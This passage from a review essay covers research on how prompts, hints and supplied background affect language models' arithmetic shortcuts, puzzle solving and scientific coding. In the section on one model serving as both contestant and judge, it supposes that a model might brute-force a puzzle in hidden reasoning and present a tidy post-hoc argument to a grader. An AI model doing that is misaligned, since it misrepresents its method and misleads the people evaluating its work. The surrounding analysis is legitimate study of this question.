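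effect of the shortcut = change in accuracy on strong problems − change in accuracy on controls

Because this compares changes in scores rather than the scores themselves, it still works if the controls are somewhat harder to begin with. But it assumes that a general improvement would be about equally large on both variants.

The subtraction also needs controls that really lack a shortcut. Zhuang and colleagues wrote a program that applied each type's shortcut mechanically. It solved at least 70% of the strong problems but only about 25% of the controls, which is what guessing would achieve. Other shortcuts may still work on the controls. The printed control, 47 × 40, can be solved as 47 × 4 with a zero on the end, or as (50 − 3) × 40 = 2,000 − 120. The rules for controls exclude multiples of 10, so this example may be unrepresentative, but it suggests that "no shortcut" is a matter of degree.

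### How often the models used shortcuts

The baseline prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the number-sense prompt encouraged estimation and brief reasoning, and the strict prompt banned shortcuts. GPT-4.1-mini, itself one of the five models, then labelled each reply as using a shortcut or not. The table gives the percentage of replies to four-digit problems that used a shortcut.

| Model | Step by step, strong | Step by step, control | Number sense, strong | Number sense, control | Strict, strong |
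|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 1 | 68 | 70 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 18 | 77 | 78 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39 | 33 | 86 | 92 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 25 | 86 | 88 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 24 | 78 | 69 | 0 |

On strong problems, the models used a shortcut spontaneously in 20–39% of replies. They did so in 68–86% of replies when the prompt encouraged it and in at most 9% when the prompt forbade it. These differences are far too large for labelling errors to explain. A human annotator checked 100 replies and found shortcuts in 40% of those to the step-by-step prompt and 88% of those to the number-sense prompt. Most disagreements between the annotator and the automatic judge were about borderline cases, such as whether rounding 4,770 to 4,800 counts as a shortcut.

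Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models can use number sense but need prompting to do so. This seems right, though their baseline probably exaggerates the gap. It asks for step-by-step reasoning, which a model may take as a request for the standard method. A prompt with only the question and the answer format might have produced more spontaneous shortcuts.

The control columns are the more worrying part of the table, because the number-sense prompt made models use shortcuts more often without making them any better at choosing when to. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1-mini used shortcuts on 20% of the strong problems and only 1% of the controls. With the number-sense prompt, it used them on 68% of the strong problems and 70% of the controls. The other models were less selective with the step-by-step prompt, and with the number-sense prompt all but Llama used shortcuts at least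 as often on the controls as on the strong problems. Many of the "shortcuts" on controls must be estimates, since the judge's definition includes approximation.

Models also used the shortcut spontaneously more often on strong problems as the numbers got longer. Between 2 and 16 digits, the rate rose from 16% to 57% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 26% to 59% for Qwen3-30B. At 16 digits, it ranged from 37% to 59% across all five models. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models increasingly discover shortcuts as problems get harder. Similarly, Caviola and colleagues cite evidence that children seldom use their most advanced strategy unless a problem demands it, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen models switch strategies as a logical task becomes more complex.

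But finding more shortcuts can't fully explain the increase, because GPT-4.1-mini's shortcut use also rose on controls, from 1% at 4 digits to 48% at 16. Those problems had few shortcuts to find, so the model probably estimated because the exact calculation was very long. Shortcut use on controls hardly changed with length for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, so their smaller rises on strong problems, of 9 and 14 percentage points, are better evidence that they found more shortcuts.

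### Gains on problems without a shortcut

The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the number-sense prompt replaced the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | 4 digits, strong | 4 digits, control | 8 digits, strong | 8 digits, control | 16 digits, strong | 16 digits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +8 | +7 | +15 | +18 | +12 | +9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +6 | −2 | +7 | +7 | +3 | +5 |
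| Qwen3-30B | +5 | 0 | +17 | +5 | +12 | +13 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2 | −12 | 0 | −7 | 0 | −16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7 | −3 | −5 | −1 | +4 | +9 |

Zhuang and colleagues highlight gains of up to 15% for capable models, little or no benefit for the two models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and losses of up to 12% on controls. Their full results range slightly wider, from a loss of 16 points for Qwen3-8B to a gain of 17 for Qwen3-30B. On two-digit problems, four of the models had little room to improve. Llama had more room, but lost 8 points on strong problems and 12 on controls.

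They explain the pattern by saying that the prompt makes models use shortcuts on every problem, but the shortcuts succeed only where valid ones exist. This fits Qwen3-8B fairly well, since its accuracy held steady on the strong problems and fell on the controls at every length. It doesn't fit GPT-4.1-mini, which gained 15 points on strong eight-digit problems and 18 on the matching controls. By the subtraction above, the effect of the shortcut is −3 points, with a standard error of about 4. For Qwen3-30B, the effect is +12 points at eight digits but −1 at 16. The prompt clearly helped these two models, but comparison with the controls provides little evidence that shortcuts were the reason.

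One possible explanation is that estimation works on many of the controls. In most of the arithmetic problems, all the options share the last half of their digits, so they differ only in the earlier digits, where a rough estimate is most informative.

The length limit may also explain some of the improvement with the number-sense prompt. Each reply could have at most 512 tokens. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 single-digit products, so even 8 tokens for each would leave none for adding them up. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models reasoning at length use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. Under the strict prompt, the limit cut off 30–60% of the replies from the Qwen and Llama models. Zhuang and colleagues don't give a figure for the step-by-step prompt, but the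 Qwen3 scores suggest that the limit mattered there too. Qwen3-30B beat the smaller Qwen3-8B on strong two-digit problems, by 100% to 97%, but lost to it by 68% to 74% at four digits and by 57% to 70% at eight. That could happen if the larger model wrote fuller working and ran out of space more often. The number-sense prompt asks for brief reasoning, so it may have helped partly by letting models finish their replies. Raising the limit, and adding a prompt that asks only for brevity, would test this.

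Some of the gain does seem to come from shortcuts. On eight-digit fraction comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 32% to 84%. If these are the 50 strong problems of that type, as is probably the case, the rise is 26 extra correct answers, out of about 60 extra across all eight types. The four-digit example compares 1110/1111 with 1111/1112. Cross-multiplying gives 1,234,320 and 1,234,321, which differ only in the last digit, so a single slip can reverse the result. The shortcut is to notice that the fractions fall short of 1 by 1/1111 and 1/1112. The second gap is smaller, so the second fraction is larger. Longer numbers make cross-multiplication much harder, but the shortcut stays as easy as before.

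### When banning shortcuts helped

GPT-4o-mini did best on four-digit problems with the strict prompt, which forbade shortcuts. It scored 90.5% on strong problems and 87.2% on controls, compared with 84.5% and 63.0% with the number-sense prompt and about 78% and 65% with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4.1-mini also did best on four-digit controls with the strict prompt, scoring 90%, compared with 83% with the number-sense prompt and 76% with the step-by-step prompt. Both models could evidently calculate better than they ordinarily did.

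The strict scores also show that a prompt can change how well a model carries out a method. When GPT-4o-mini switched from the step-by-step prompt to the number-sense prompt, its shortcut use on strong problems rose by 50 points and its accuracy by about 6. If each method's accuracy had stayed fixed, shortcuts would have to be about 12 points more accurate than calculation, and banning them should have lowered overall accuracy to about 75%. Instead, accuracy rose to 90.5%, presumably because working digit by digit was much more reliable than the model's default calculation.

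At eight digits the advantage disappeared. Strong problems and controls should be about equally hard under the strict prompt, which nearly eliminates shortcuts. GPT-4.1-mini's strict scores on them were 91% and 90% at four digits, but 60% and 29% at eight. The judge found shortcuts in 18% of the strict replies to strong eight-digit problems, too few to explain a 31-point gap. The long controls therefore seem to be harder for other reasons, and a general improvement might not affect both variants equally.

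### Estimating where it doesn't work

The number-sense prompt works well for 98 × 34 because a model can follow it and still get an exact answer. That isn't possible for many controls. For example, 33 × 87 is a control for the option-elimination type, with options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. A model that rounds 87 up to 90 gets 2,970 and will naturally choose 2,973. The correct answer is 2,871, because rounding added three extra 33s, or 99. An estimate is safe only if its error is less than half the distance from the right answer to the nearest wrong option, so here the error must be under 51.

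A model can correct the estimate by subtracting 99, but on longer numbers this can take as much work as the original multiplication. The model must then either calculate despite the instruction or rely on a rough answer. At 16 digits, Qwen3-8B with the number-sense prompt used a shortcut on 98% of the controls, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. A general instruction not to calculate has the same weakness when some problems need calculation.

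A valid shortcut doesn't always help. Qwen3-8B used shortcuts in 86% of its replies to strong four-digit problems, with no improvement. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often a strategy appears in successful solutions from whether it helps a particular model when given as advice. They tested Qwen3-8B and another small model on competition mathematics, and the strategies that appeared most often weren't reliably the ones that helped. A small model may be able to identify a shortcut and still make mistakes in carrying it out.

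Models can overuse clever strategies even without an instruction. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 well-known riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. With extended reasoning off, the models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, and usually read the altered versions literally. Models that had memorised more of the riddles also solved more of them, but memorisation of a given riddle was associated with lower accuracy on its altered version. The wording of the problem seems to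 have had much the same effect as the number-sense prompt had in arithmetic.

### Recognising and writing shortcut problems

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the models whether each problem could be solved significantly faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for all 251 problems, so it was right about all the strong ones and wrong about all the controls, for a score of 66%. No other model scored higher. GPT-4.1-mini came closest to distinguishing the two groups, answering yes for 89% of the strong problems and no for 16% of the controls.

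The models may still be able to tell the difference. "Yes" is a reasonable answer for a control like 47 × 40, and GPT-4.1-mini was highly selective when it solved four-digit problems step by step, more so than in its answers to the direct question. The two GPT models did better at classifying finished solutions as shortcut or standard calculation. GPT-4.1-mini classified 91% of 80 solutions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 70%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were standard calculations that it called shortcuts.

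The models did badly at writing new problems. Each model received 96 requests to write a matched pair, one problem with a given type of shortcut and one without, and a program ran six checks on each pair. Qwen3-30B passed all six on 23 pairs, Qwen3-8B on 19, GPT-4.1-mini on 17, GPT-4o-mini on 9 and Llama on 2. The most common failure was that the problem meant to have a shortcut didn't have one. Llama, for example, proposed rounding both factors of 8,500 × 9,600 to 10,000, which gives an answer more than 20% too high. GPT-4.1-mini made a different mistake when it gave its own estimate of 1,980 × 2,050 (4,000,000) as the exact value, which is 4,059,000.

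The program was sometimes too strict. It rejected GPT-4o-mini's 4,800 × 2,100, even though rounding to 5,000 × 2,000 gives 10,000,000, close to the true answer of 10,080,000. That is a good shortcut by ordinary standards, but the request was for rounding to powers of 10. The totals were low partly because a pair had to pass all six checks, and more than half of each model's pairs passed four or five.

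### Training a model to prefer shortcuts

Prompting a model for shortcuts made it overuse them, so Zhuang and colleagues tried training instead. For each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, they paired a shortcut solution with a longer conventional one. In one version of the training, they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the shortcut solution, then tested it on 200 other problems.

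Spontaneous shortcut use rose only from 10.0% to 11.5% of replies, and accuracy with the step-by-step prompt rose from 64.5% to 67.0%. The best result came from a version trained on a combined set of solutions, which reached 68.0% with the number-sense prompt, up from 65.0% before training, but the difference is six problems and could easily be luck. With that prompt, training also reduced shortcut use from 36.5% of replies to 23.5%. Llama improved much more after training on both kinds of solution, from 21.5% to 37.5% with the step-by-step prompt. Its shortcut use fell from 5.5% to 4.0%, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as seeing worked solutions of any kind.

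In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) trained two Qwen models towards one multiplication method at a time (columns, splitting a factor into parts, or rounding and correcting). Of the 235 answers that changed between right and wrong, 230 became wrong. Training on the layout of worked solutions, without any particular method, also did much more harm than good. The damage may therefore have come from the artificial training examples rather than from forcing a method on the models.

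### Newer models and the game of 24

All five models in the SenseMath experiment are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a larger model that writes thousands of tokens would need a shortcut much less. Balter and colleagues tested several newer models on multiplication without answer options. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits, so two four-digit numbers without zeros score 8 × 8 = 64. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 50% at a score of about 69, so four-digit multiplication was still hard for it in their set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a score of 100 and began to make them only at about 360, or roughly two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. Shortcuts could still help newer models that have to answer quickly, but researchers will learn little about shortcuts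 from the accuracy of a model that has enough tokens to calculate everything.

On short problems, a shortcut in a model's reply may not be how it got the answer. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models it covers solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written working, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones that way. A capable model may therefore compute 98 × 34 before it writes anything.

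In the game of 24, a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. With 0, 15, 39 and 81, a player with good number sense might notice that 39 − 15 is 24 and that multiplying 81 by 0 gets rid of the other two numbers. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave three reasoning models 25 easier and 25 harder games. They told the models not to write or use any code, even while thinking, because a program could search every combination. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of the easier games and 65% of the harder ones, compared with 62% and 32% for DeepSeek R1 and 85% and 22% for ChatGPT o3.

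Rahman and Mishra see these results as evidence of a fragile number sense. Their study can't show how the ban on code affected accuracy, because they didn't run the same models on the same games with code allowed. The ban also left the models free to search by hand, and some wrote very long chains of trial and error on the harder games. The ban stopped Gemini and DeepSeek from using code, but ChatGPT kept using it until the researchers switched off its coding tool.

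## Puzzles and competition problems: hints, and instructions against brute force

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave seven models the same puzzles with and without an instruction against brute force, and with and without a hint. This comparison was missing for the game of 24. They used a model to identify which replies used brute force. The instruction reduced brute force, mainly in the strongest model, but barely changed accuracy. Hints had a modest effect on both brute force and accuracy.

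The puzzles come from Braingle, a website where users post and rate brain teasers. Han and colleagues took the 250 hardest in mathematics and the 250 hardest in logic. Students from a college mathematics club then removed the ambiguous ones, which left 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. Almost all the accuracy scores are multiples of 0.4%, or one puzzle in 250, so they probably still include the removed puzzles.

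The plain prompt isn't quite neutral, because it tells the model that it is an excellent mathematician, willing to follow very long chains of reasoning, and asks it to spell out every step. The rigour prompt adds that brute force, guess-and-check, unnecessary code and any step without a full justification will earn "no credit". It resembles a no-computation instruction, but it bans search rather than calculation. It also demands justification, so either the ban or that demand could be responsible for its effects. The other two prompts are the plain and rigour prompts with a hint added. The hints came from Braingle, or from the students where Braingle had none.

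### Less brute force, similar accuracy

Each cell in the table shows the percentage accuracy on the mathematics puzzles, followed in brackets by the percentage of replies labelled as brute force. The last three models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs.

| Model | Plain | Rigour | Hint | Rigour and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 79.6 (13) | 79.6 (6) | 82.8 (10) | 81.2 (7) |
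| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8 (20) | 70.2 (18) | 72.4 (21) | 72.8 (14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 (24) | 65.2 (20) | 69.2 (21) | 72.0 (17) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0 (41) | 55.6 (38) | 56.0 (38) | 58.8 (36) |
| Llama 70B | 42.4 (34) | 40.8 (33) | 45.6 (28) | 44.2 (32) |
| Qwen 14B | 41.2 (38) | 44.0 (34) | 44.0 (38) | 42.6 (38) |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17.2 (36) | 16.4 (36) | 15.2 (38) | 17.6 (36) |
| Average | 53.0 (29) | 53.1 (26) | 55.0 (28) | 55.6 (26) |

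The effect was clearest for o3, which used brute force half as often with the rigour prompt while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. On the logic puzzles, its brute-force rate fell from 18% to 13% with the rigour prompt and to 6% with both additions. Over both sets of puzzles, the fall with both additions is about four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. For most other models, the rigour prompt changed the rate by only a few points, and on logic puzzles the rate rose slightly for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 1.5B.

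o3 stopped using brute force in only 7% of its replies, so even a method 30 points more accurate would have raised its score by just 2 points. The flat score is therefore weak evidence about whether brute force works better or worse than insight.

Hints raised accuracy in 12 of the 14 comparisons with the plain prompt. The average gain was 2.0 points in mathematics and 3.5 in logic, or nearly 100 more correct answers out of about 3,500. The rigour prompt alone added 0.1 points in mathematics and 1.5 in logic. DeepSeek R1 gained 5.6 points from the mathematics hints, one of the largest improvements, but that is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one model's result.

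Han and colleagues conclude that simply discouraging brute force brings "minimal benefit", but in the conference slides for *Creativity or Brute Force?* they call prompting "a powerful mechanism" for making models solve problems more like people. The first description fits most of the models, but the second fits o3 better.

o3's accuracy with both additions also differs between the text and the table. The text gives 88.8% on the mathematics puzzles and 80.5% on the 50 hardest, but the table gives 81.2% and 68.0%. A score out of 50 can't come to 80.5%, but 33 out of 41 does, so the higher figures probably leave out puzzles on which o3 returned nothing. It sometimes gave no answer to the hardest puzzles, however long it had to think. The table's figures are safer to use because a missing answer is still a failure to solve the puzzle.

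The brute-force rates also leave out empty replies. In mathematics, o3's percentages fit totals of only 188 to 199 replies. The human solutions on Braingle used brute force on 13% of all the mathematics puzzles, but on only 10–11% of those for which o3's reply has a label. The puzzles with missing replies therefore seem to lend themselves more to brute force, and o3's true rate may be somewhat higher than the table suggests.

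With the plain prompt, o3 used brute force about as often as the human solvers did, though mostly on different puzzles. In 19 of its 26 brute-force replies, o3 was working on a puzzle that the human solvers had solved without brute force.

### Where the instruction helped and where a hint was necessary

The effects depended on the type of puzzle. On about 20 arithmetic puzzles, the rigour prompt cut o3's brute-force replies from five to one. DeepSeek R1's went from seven to six with the rigour prompt, stayed at seven with the hint, and fell to one with both. DeepSeek V3 used brute force on 16 or 17 puzzles whatever the prompt.

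Word puzzles gave a different result. In one of them, each of nine symbols stands for one of five letters, and the code must be read as two English words with opposite meanings ("religious" and "atheistic"). There are almost two million possible strings of letters, and the meanings are the only clue. On the 15 puzzles of this type, DeepSeek R1 used brute force eight times with the plain prompt, 11 times with the rigour prompt and twice with a hint. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a hint can give the model another method, which a ban on search doesn't do.

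Han and colleagues also tested whether models use brute force because they can't understand the insight. They had each model summarise the human solutions, and o3 judged whether the summaries were adequate. With the plain prompt, the three strongest models used brute force in mathematics about as often whether or not their summaries were adequate. DeepSeek R1's rate was 20% in both cases. With both the rigour prompt and a hint, its rate fell to 13% where its summary was adequate and rose to 26% where it wasn't. Gemini and o3 showed the same pattern. Prompts seem to help a model use an insight mainly when it can understand that insight, although R1's summaries were inadequate for only about 35 puzzles.

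### One model as contestant and judge

o3 judged all of this and was also one of the models tested. This probably matters little for correctness, because o3 only had to compare each answer with the human solution. Han and colleagues checked 20 of its judgements for each model and found no mistakes. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to 14% for any one model, but if the checks covered all seven models, the average error rate is unlikely to exceed about 2%.

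Those checks covered only correctness, and brute force is harder to judge. If o3 judged its own style of solution leniently, it would look more insightful than the other models. Leniency wouldn't explain why o3's brute-force rate fell between prompts, but a change in how o3 wrote up its solutions could. The rigour prompt states that brute force will earn no credit, and the judge receives only the reply, so a model could search by brute force in its hidden reasoning and then write out a tidy argument.

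One of the printed puzzles shows how hard this would be to detect. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. If Sue gives Sandy a certain sum, they will have the same amount. If Sandy gives Sue that sum instead, Sue will have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

The two transfers put Sue's and Sandy's amounts in the ratio 7 to 5. With no instruction against brute force, o3 worked this out and then wrote that "a direct check" gave $538,461 for Sue and $384,615 for Sandy. A full check would cover 142,857 pairs. When told to avoid brute force, it used algebra. If Sue's amount has n digits, d is the first and R is the number formed by the rest, then Sandy has 10R + d and the ratio gives:

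65R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)

The expression in brackets is never a multiple of 5, so d must be 5. The expression must then be a multiple of 13, which first happens when n is 6. Then R is 38,461, which gives the same answer as before.

The second solution is much better, and a person could do it on paper. But it still requires trying the possible values of n, a step the printed reply skips by going straight to n = 6. o3 may also have found the number by search and added the algebra afterwards.

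### The most useful clue, left until last

Han and colleagues use another puzzle to argue that o3 makes poor use of the information it receives. In Braingle's *Rex and Ralph*, the solver has to find a six-digit number, ABCDEF, from these clues:

- All six digits are different, and they add up to the two-digit number EF.
- A + B = E + F.
- The two-digit numbers AB, CD and EF are all prime.
- Add together the number, its rotations by one digit to the left and right, its rotations by one pair to the left and right, and the number with its halves swapped. The first and last digits of the total are E and F, in some order.

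In the last clue, each digit appears exactly once in every column of the six numbers. Every column therefore adds up to the sum of the digits, which is EF, and the total is EF × 111,111. If EF is 23, the total is 2,555,553, which starts with 2 and ends with 3 as required. If EF is 29, the total is 3,222,219, which starts with 3 instead of 2 because of carrying. The clue works only when E + F is less than 10.

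Six different digits add up to between 15 and 39, so EF must be 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 or 37. The long clue rules out 19, 29 and 37. Combining the first two clues gives C + D = 8E − F. If EF were 17, C + D would be 1, which would need a second 1. If EF were 31, C + D would be 23, which is too much for two digits. So EF is 23, A + B is 5 and C + D is 13. The only primes that fit are 41 and 67, so the number is 416723.

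The human solution on Braingle starts with the long clue. o3 found the right number but used that clue as a final check, writing out all six numbers and adding them. Han and colleagues suggest that o3 leaves the longest clues until last because they look hardest, and that this made it consider far more candidates.

Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single solution, and the order of the clues need not add much work. A solver who finds C + D = 8E − F from the short clues has only four candidates left (416723, 476129, 830729 and 836129) before reaching the long one. o3 clearly did miss the pattern that makes the addition unnecessary.

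The long clue that Han and colleagues call a hint is part of the puzzle. The actual hint on Braingle's page only explains terms such as "digital sum" and "rotating", so it can't point the solver to a method. If many Braingle hints are similar, the experiment understates how much a good hint about method would help.

### Better solutions with the same answers

For an earlier experiment, Mao, Kim and Zhou (*CHAMP*, 2024) collected 270 high-school competition problems and wrote two kinds of help for solving them. Concepts are general facts, such as the formula for the square of a sum, and hints are tricks or strategies for a particular problem. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Not All Gap Correction Helps* (2026).

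One problem asks for the smallest value of √((a+c)(b+d)) − √(ab) − √(cd) − 1, where a, b, c and d are non-negative. The hint is to compare the first root with the sum of the other two by squaring both. The squares differ by ad + bc − 2√(abcd), which equals (√(ad) − √(bc))² and so can't be negative. The smallest value is therefore −1. A model could also get −1 by setting all four letters to 1 and guessing that nothing smaller is possible, and it would get the same accuracy score as a model that proved it.

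Hints raised accuracy most for the stronger models. When the prompt contained no concepts, hints raised GPT-4 from 41.9% to 51.9%, Llama 3 70B from 37.8% to 47.0% and Mixtral 8x22B from 36.7% to 47.4%. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, rose from 58.1% to 62.2%. Giving the models the first third of a worked solution raised accuracy by about as much. Weaker models gained little from hints, and Mistral 7B lost 2.6 points. Concepts without hints made little difference to most models, perhaps because the models had already learned the general facts.

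Unlike Han and colleagues, Mao and colleagues then read 540 solutions by hand and marked the first mistake in each. Half came from a plain prompt and half from a prompt with the relevant concepts and hints. The next table gives numbers of solutions, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Problems | Right answer, plain | Right answer, with help | Fully correct, plain | Fully correct, with help |
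|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 37 | 36 | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 30 |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 68 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 111 | 114 | 32 | 64 |

With the help, right answers rose only from 111 to 114, but fully correct solutions doubled from 32 to 64. Recording only the answers would have made the help look almost useless. With the plain prompt, more than two-thirds of the right answers came with a mistake in the working, partly because the answers are often easy to guess. Always giving the most common answer of each type, such as "no" or 0, would score 33%.

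Some of the improvement may come from hints supplying steps that the model would otherwise have got wrong, rather than from better reasoning. Mao and colleagues put some of the arithmetic into the hints, such as 1971 = 27 × 73, because models of the time were bad at factorising. A fully correct solution with a hint is therefore a smaller achievement than one without, though the hints clearly changed the quality of the working.

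### Wrong and unrelated hints

Mao and colleagues tested misleading concepts by replacing each useful concept with a random one from the same area of mathematics. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 51.9%, and most of the other models' accuracy fell slightly. It isn't clear that presenting irrelevant concepts as relevant caused the drop, because GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell even further, to 51.1%, when it had to recall the correct concept by name in a separate exchange before solving the problem. Mao and colleagues suggest that concepts may clash with the approach a model would otherwise have taken, which could happen with good concepts as well as bad ones. They didn't test misleading hints, because they expected a hint for one problem to look like nonsense when attached to another.

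In *Give me a hint*, Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) tested this on 700 problems from MATH, 100 from each of seven topics. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a correct hint and a wrong hint for each problem, and a third hint came from an unrelated problem. For 98 × 14, a wrong hint might be to multiply 100 by 14 and add 28, and an unrelated hint might be that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for 11 models. A base model is trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

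| Type of model | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint | Unrelated hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 billion parameters) | 33.1 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Base | 53.9 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 28.7 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 54.7 | 56.0 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| Trained for mathematics | 61.8 | 64.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Closed (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash) | 66.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| All models | 53.6 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 46.3 |

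On average, wrong hints and unrelated hints lowered scores by about the same amount, and each lowered them more than a right hint raised them. But base models and the two closed models showed opposite patterns. Unrelated hints lowered base models' scores by 25 points, far more than wrong hints did. The closed models scored slightly higher with unrelated hints than with no hint, though that rise could easily be luck.

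A likely explanation is that a capable model ignores a fact about triangles because it has nothing to do with multiplication. A base model may treat the hint as part of the text to continue, and start working on the wrong problem. Wrong hints are harder to dismiss because they concern the problem being solved and may be partly true. For example, the hint to add 28 still points to the useful fact that 98 is close to 100.

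In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, wrong hints lowered accuracy by 6 points for the mathematics models but by only 1.3 for the closed models. They report a drastic fall for every type of model, which hardly describes the closed ones. Extra text may also be harmful even when it is correct. Adding a worked solution to a different problem on the same topic lowered average accuracy from 53.6% to 48.2%, and a solution with mistakes lowered it only slightly further, to 47.6%.

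The experiment has two other weaknesses. Gemini wrote the hints from the problems alone, so some of the "right" hints may have been wrong, and one of the models tested came from the same family. Agrawal and colleagues also recorded only accuracy, so they can't tell whether models followed the wrong hints or were merely distracted by them. Finding out would require labelling the replies, as Zhuang and colleagues did for shortcuts in arithmetic.

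Few of these models were trained to reason at length, and there seems to be no comparable test of wrong method hints on newer reasoning models. The closest experiments insert text into the reasoning trace, where the model may treat it as its own work. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) did this with 15 open models. One test inserted misleading reasoning to see whether a model could return to its original correct path. Another inserted correct but unfinished reasoning from a different model to see whether this helped a model solve problems it couldn't solve alone, and almost none of the models benefited.

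*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) tested a small Qwen model by starting its reasoning traces with a single mistake. Even after training on such traces, the model solved only 24% of the problems, compared with 41% without the mistake. A version with standard training did equally well without the mistake but was worse at recovering from mistakes.

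A wrong hint in the prompt may be easier to resist, because the model can recognise it as someone else's suggestion and test it. In an encouraging example from *HintMR* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model received a sequence of hints written by another small model. The first hint was poor, but the later ones led the reasoning model to the correct answer. It needed seven hints, the same number as when a larger model wrote them.

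## Supplying the method: background for scientific code and an algorithm for a puzzle

The hints in the last section pointed towards a method and left the model to work out the rest. If the score rises when a prompt supplies the whole method, that suggests the model lacked the knowledge, while an unchanged score suggests that it can't carry the method out reliably, as Xu and colleagues suspected about physical principles.

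Neither inference is reliable on its own. The added text may do something besides supply knowledge, such as repeat an instruction that the model had not followed. A score may stay low because the model did not use the method or the tests rejected correct answers.

### Scientific code with and without background

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) collects 80 programming problems from the everyday work of researchers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each main problem is divided into smaller steps, 338 in all. The model writes a Python function for each step, and a main problem counts as solved only if every function passes its tests.

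In the standard setting, the prompt contains no scientific background but tells the model to recall useful knowledge. In the other setting, the prompt includes the facts and reasoning that the step requires, written by scientists, so the model mostly has to write code. All ten models did better with the background, and the average share of steps solved rose from 20.3% to 27.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, solved 8 of the 65 main problems in the test set with the background, up from 3 without it.

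Tian and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the models lacked knowledge and reasoning ability in these fields. The 72% of steps that still failed turned out to be unreliable evidence of a much larger weakness in writing the code, though the same logic would suggest one.

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked the test problems one by one and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. One prompt, for example, asked for a filter that passes only frequencies strictly above a cut-off, but the reference answer included the cut-off itself. With the background supplied, twelve recent models solved 45–60% of the steps on the original benchmark and 84–98% on the corrected one. Some corrections added information, such as a choice of sign that the original prompt had left open, but no solver could have worked that out from the science.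 Most of these models' apparent failures of execution therefore came from defects in the benchmark. The 2024 models may also have had real trouble with the coding, but nobody seems to have rerun them on the corrected problems.

The table gives the percentage of steps and main problems solved in each setting. The first three models took the original test, and the other five took the corrected one.

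| Model | Steps, no background | Steps, background | Main problems, no background | Main problems, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 14.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 35.4 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1 | 90.2 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 57.8 | 78.1 |
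| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 97.2 | 51.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 65.6 | 90.6 |

In 2024 the background reduced the number of failed steps by at most 14%. On the corrected test it reduced them by 56–86%, depending on the model. The newer models write better code and the corrected test is fairer, so the background can fix a larger share of the remaining failures.

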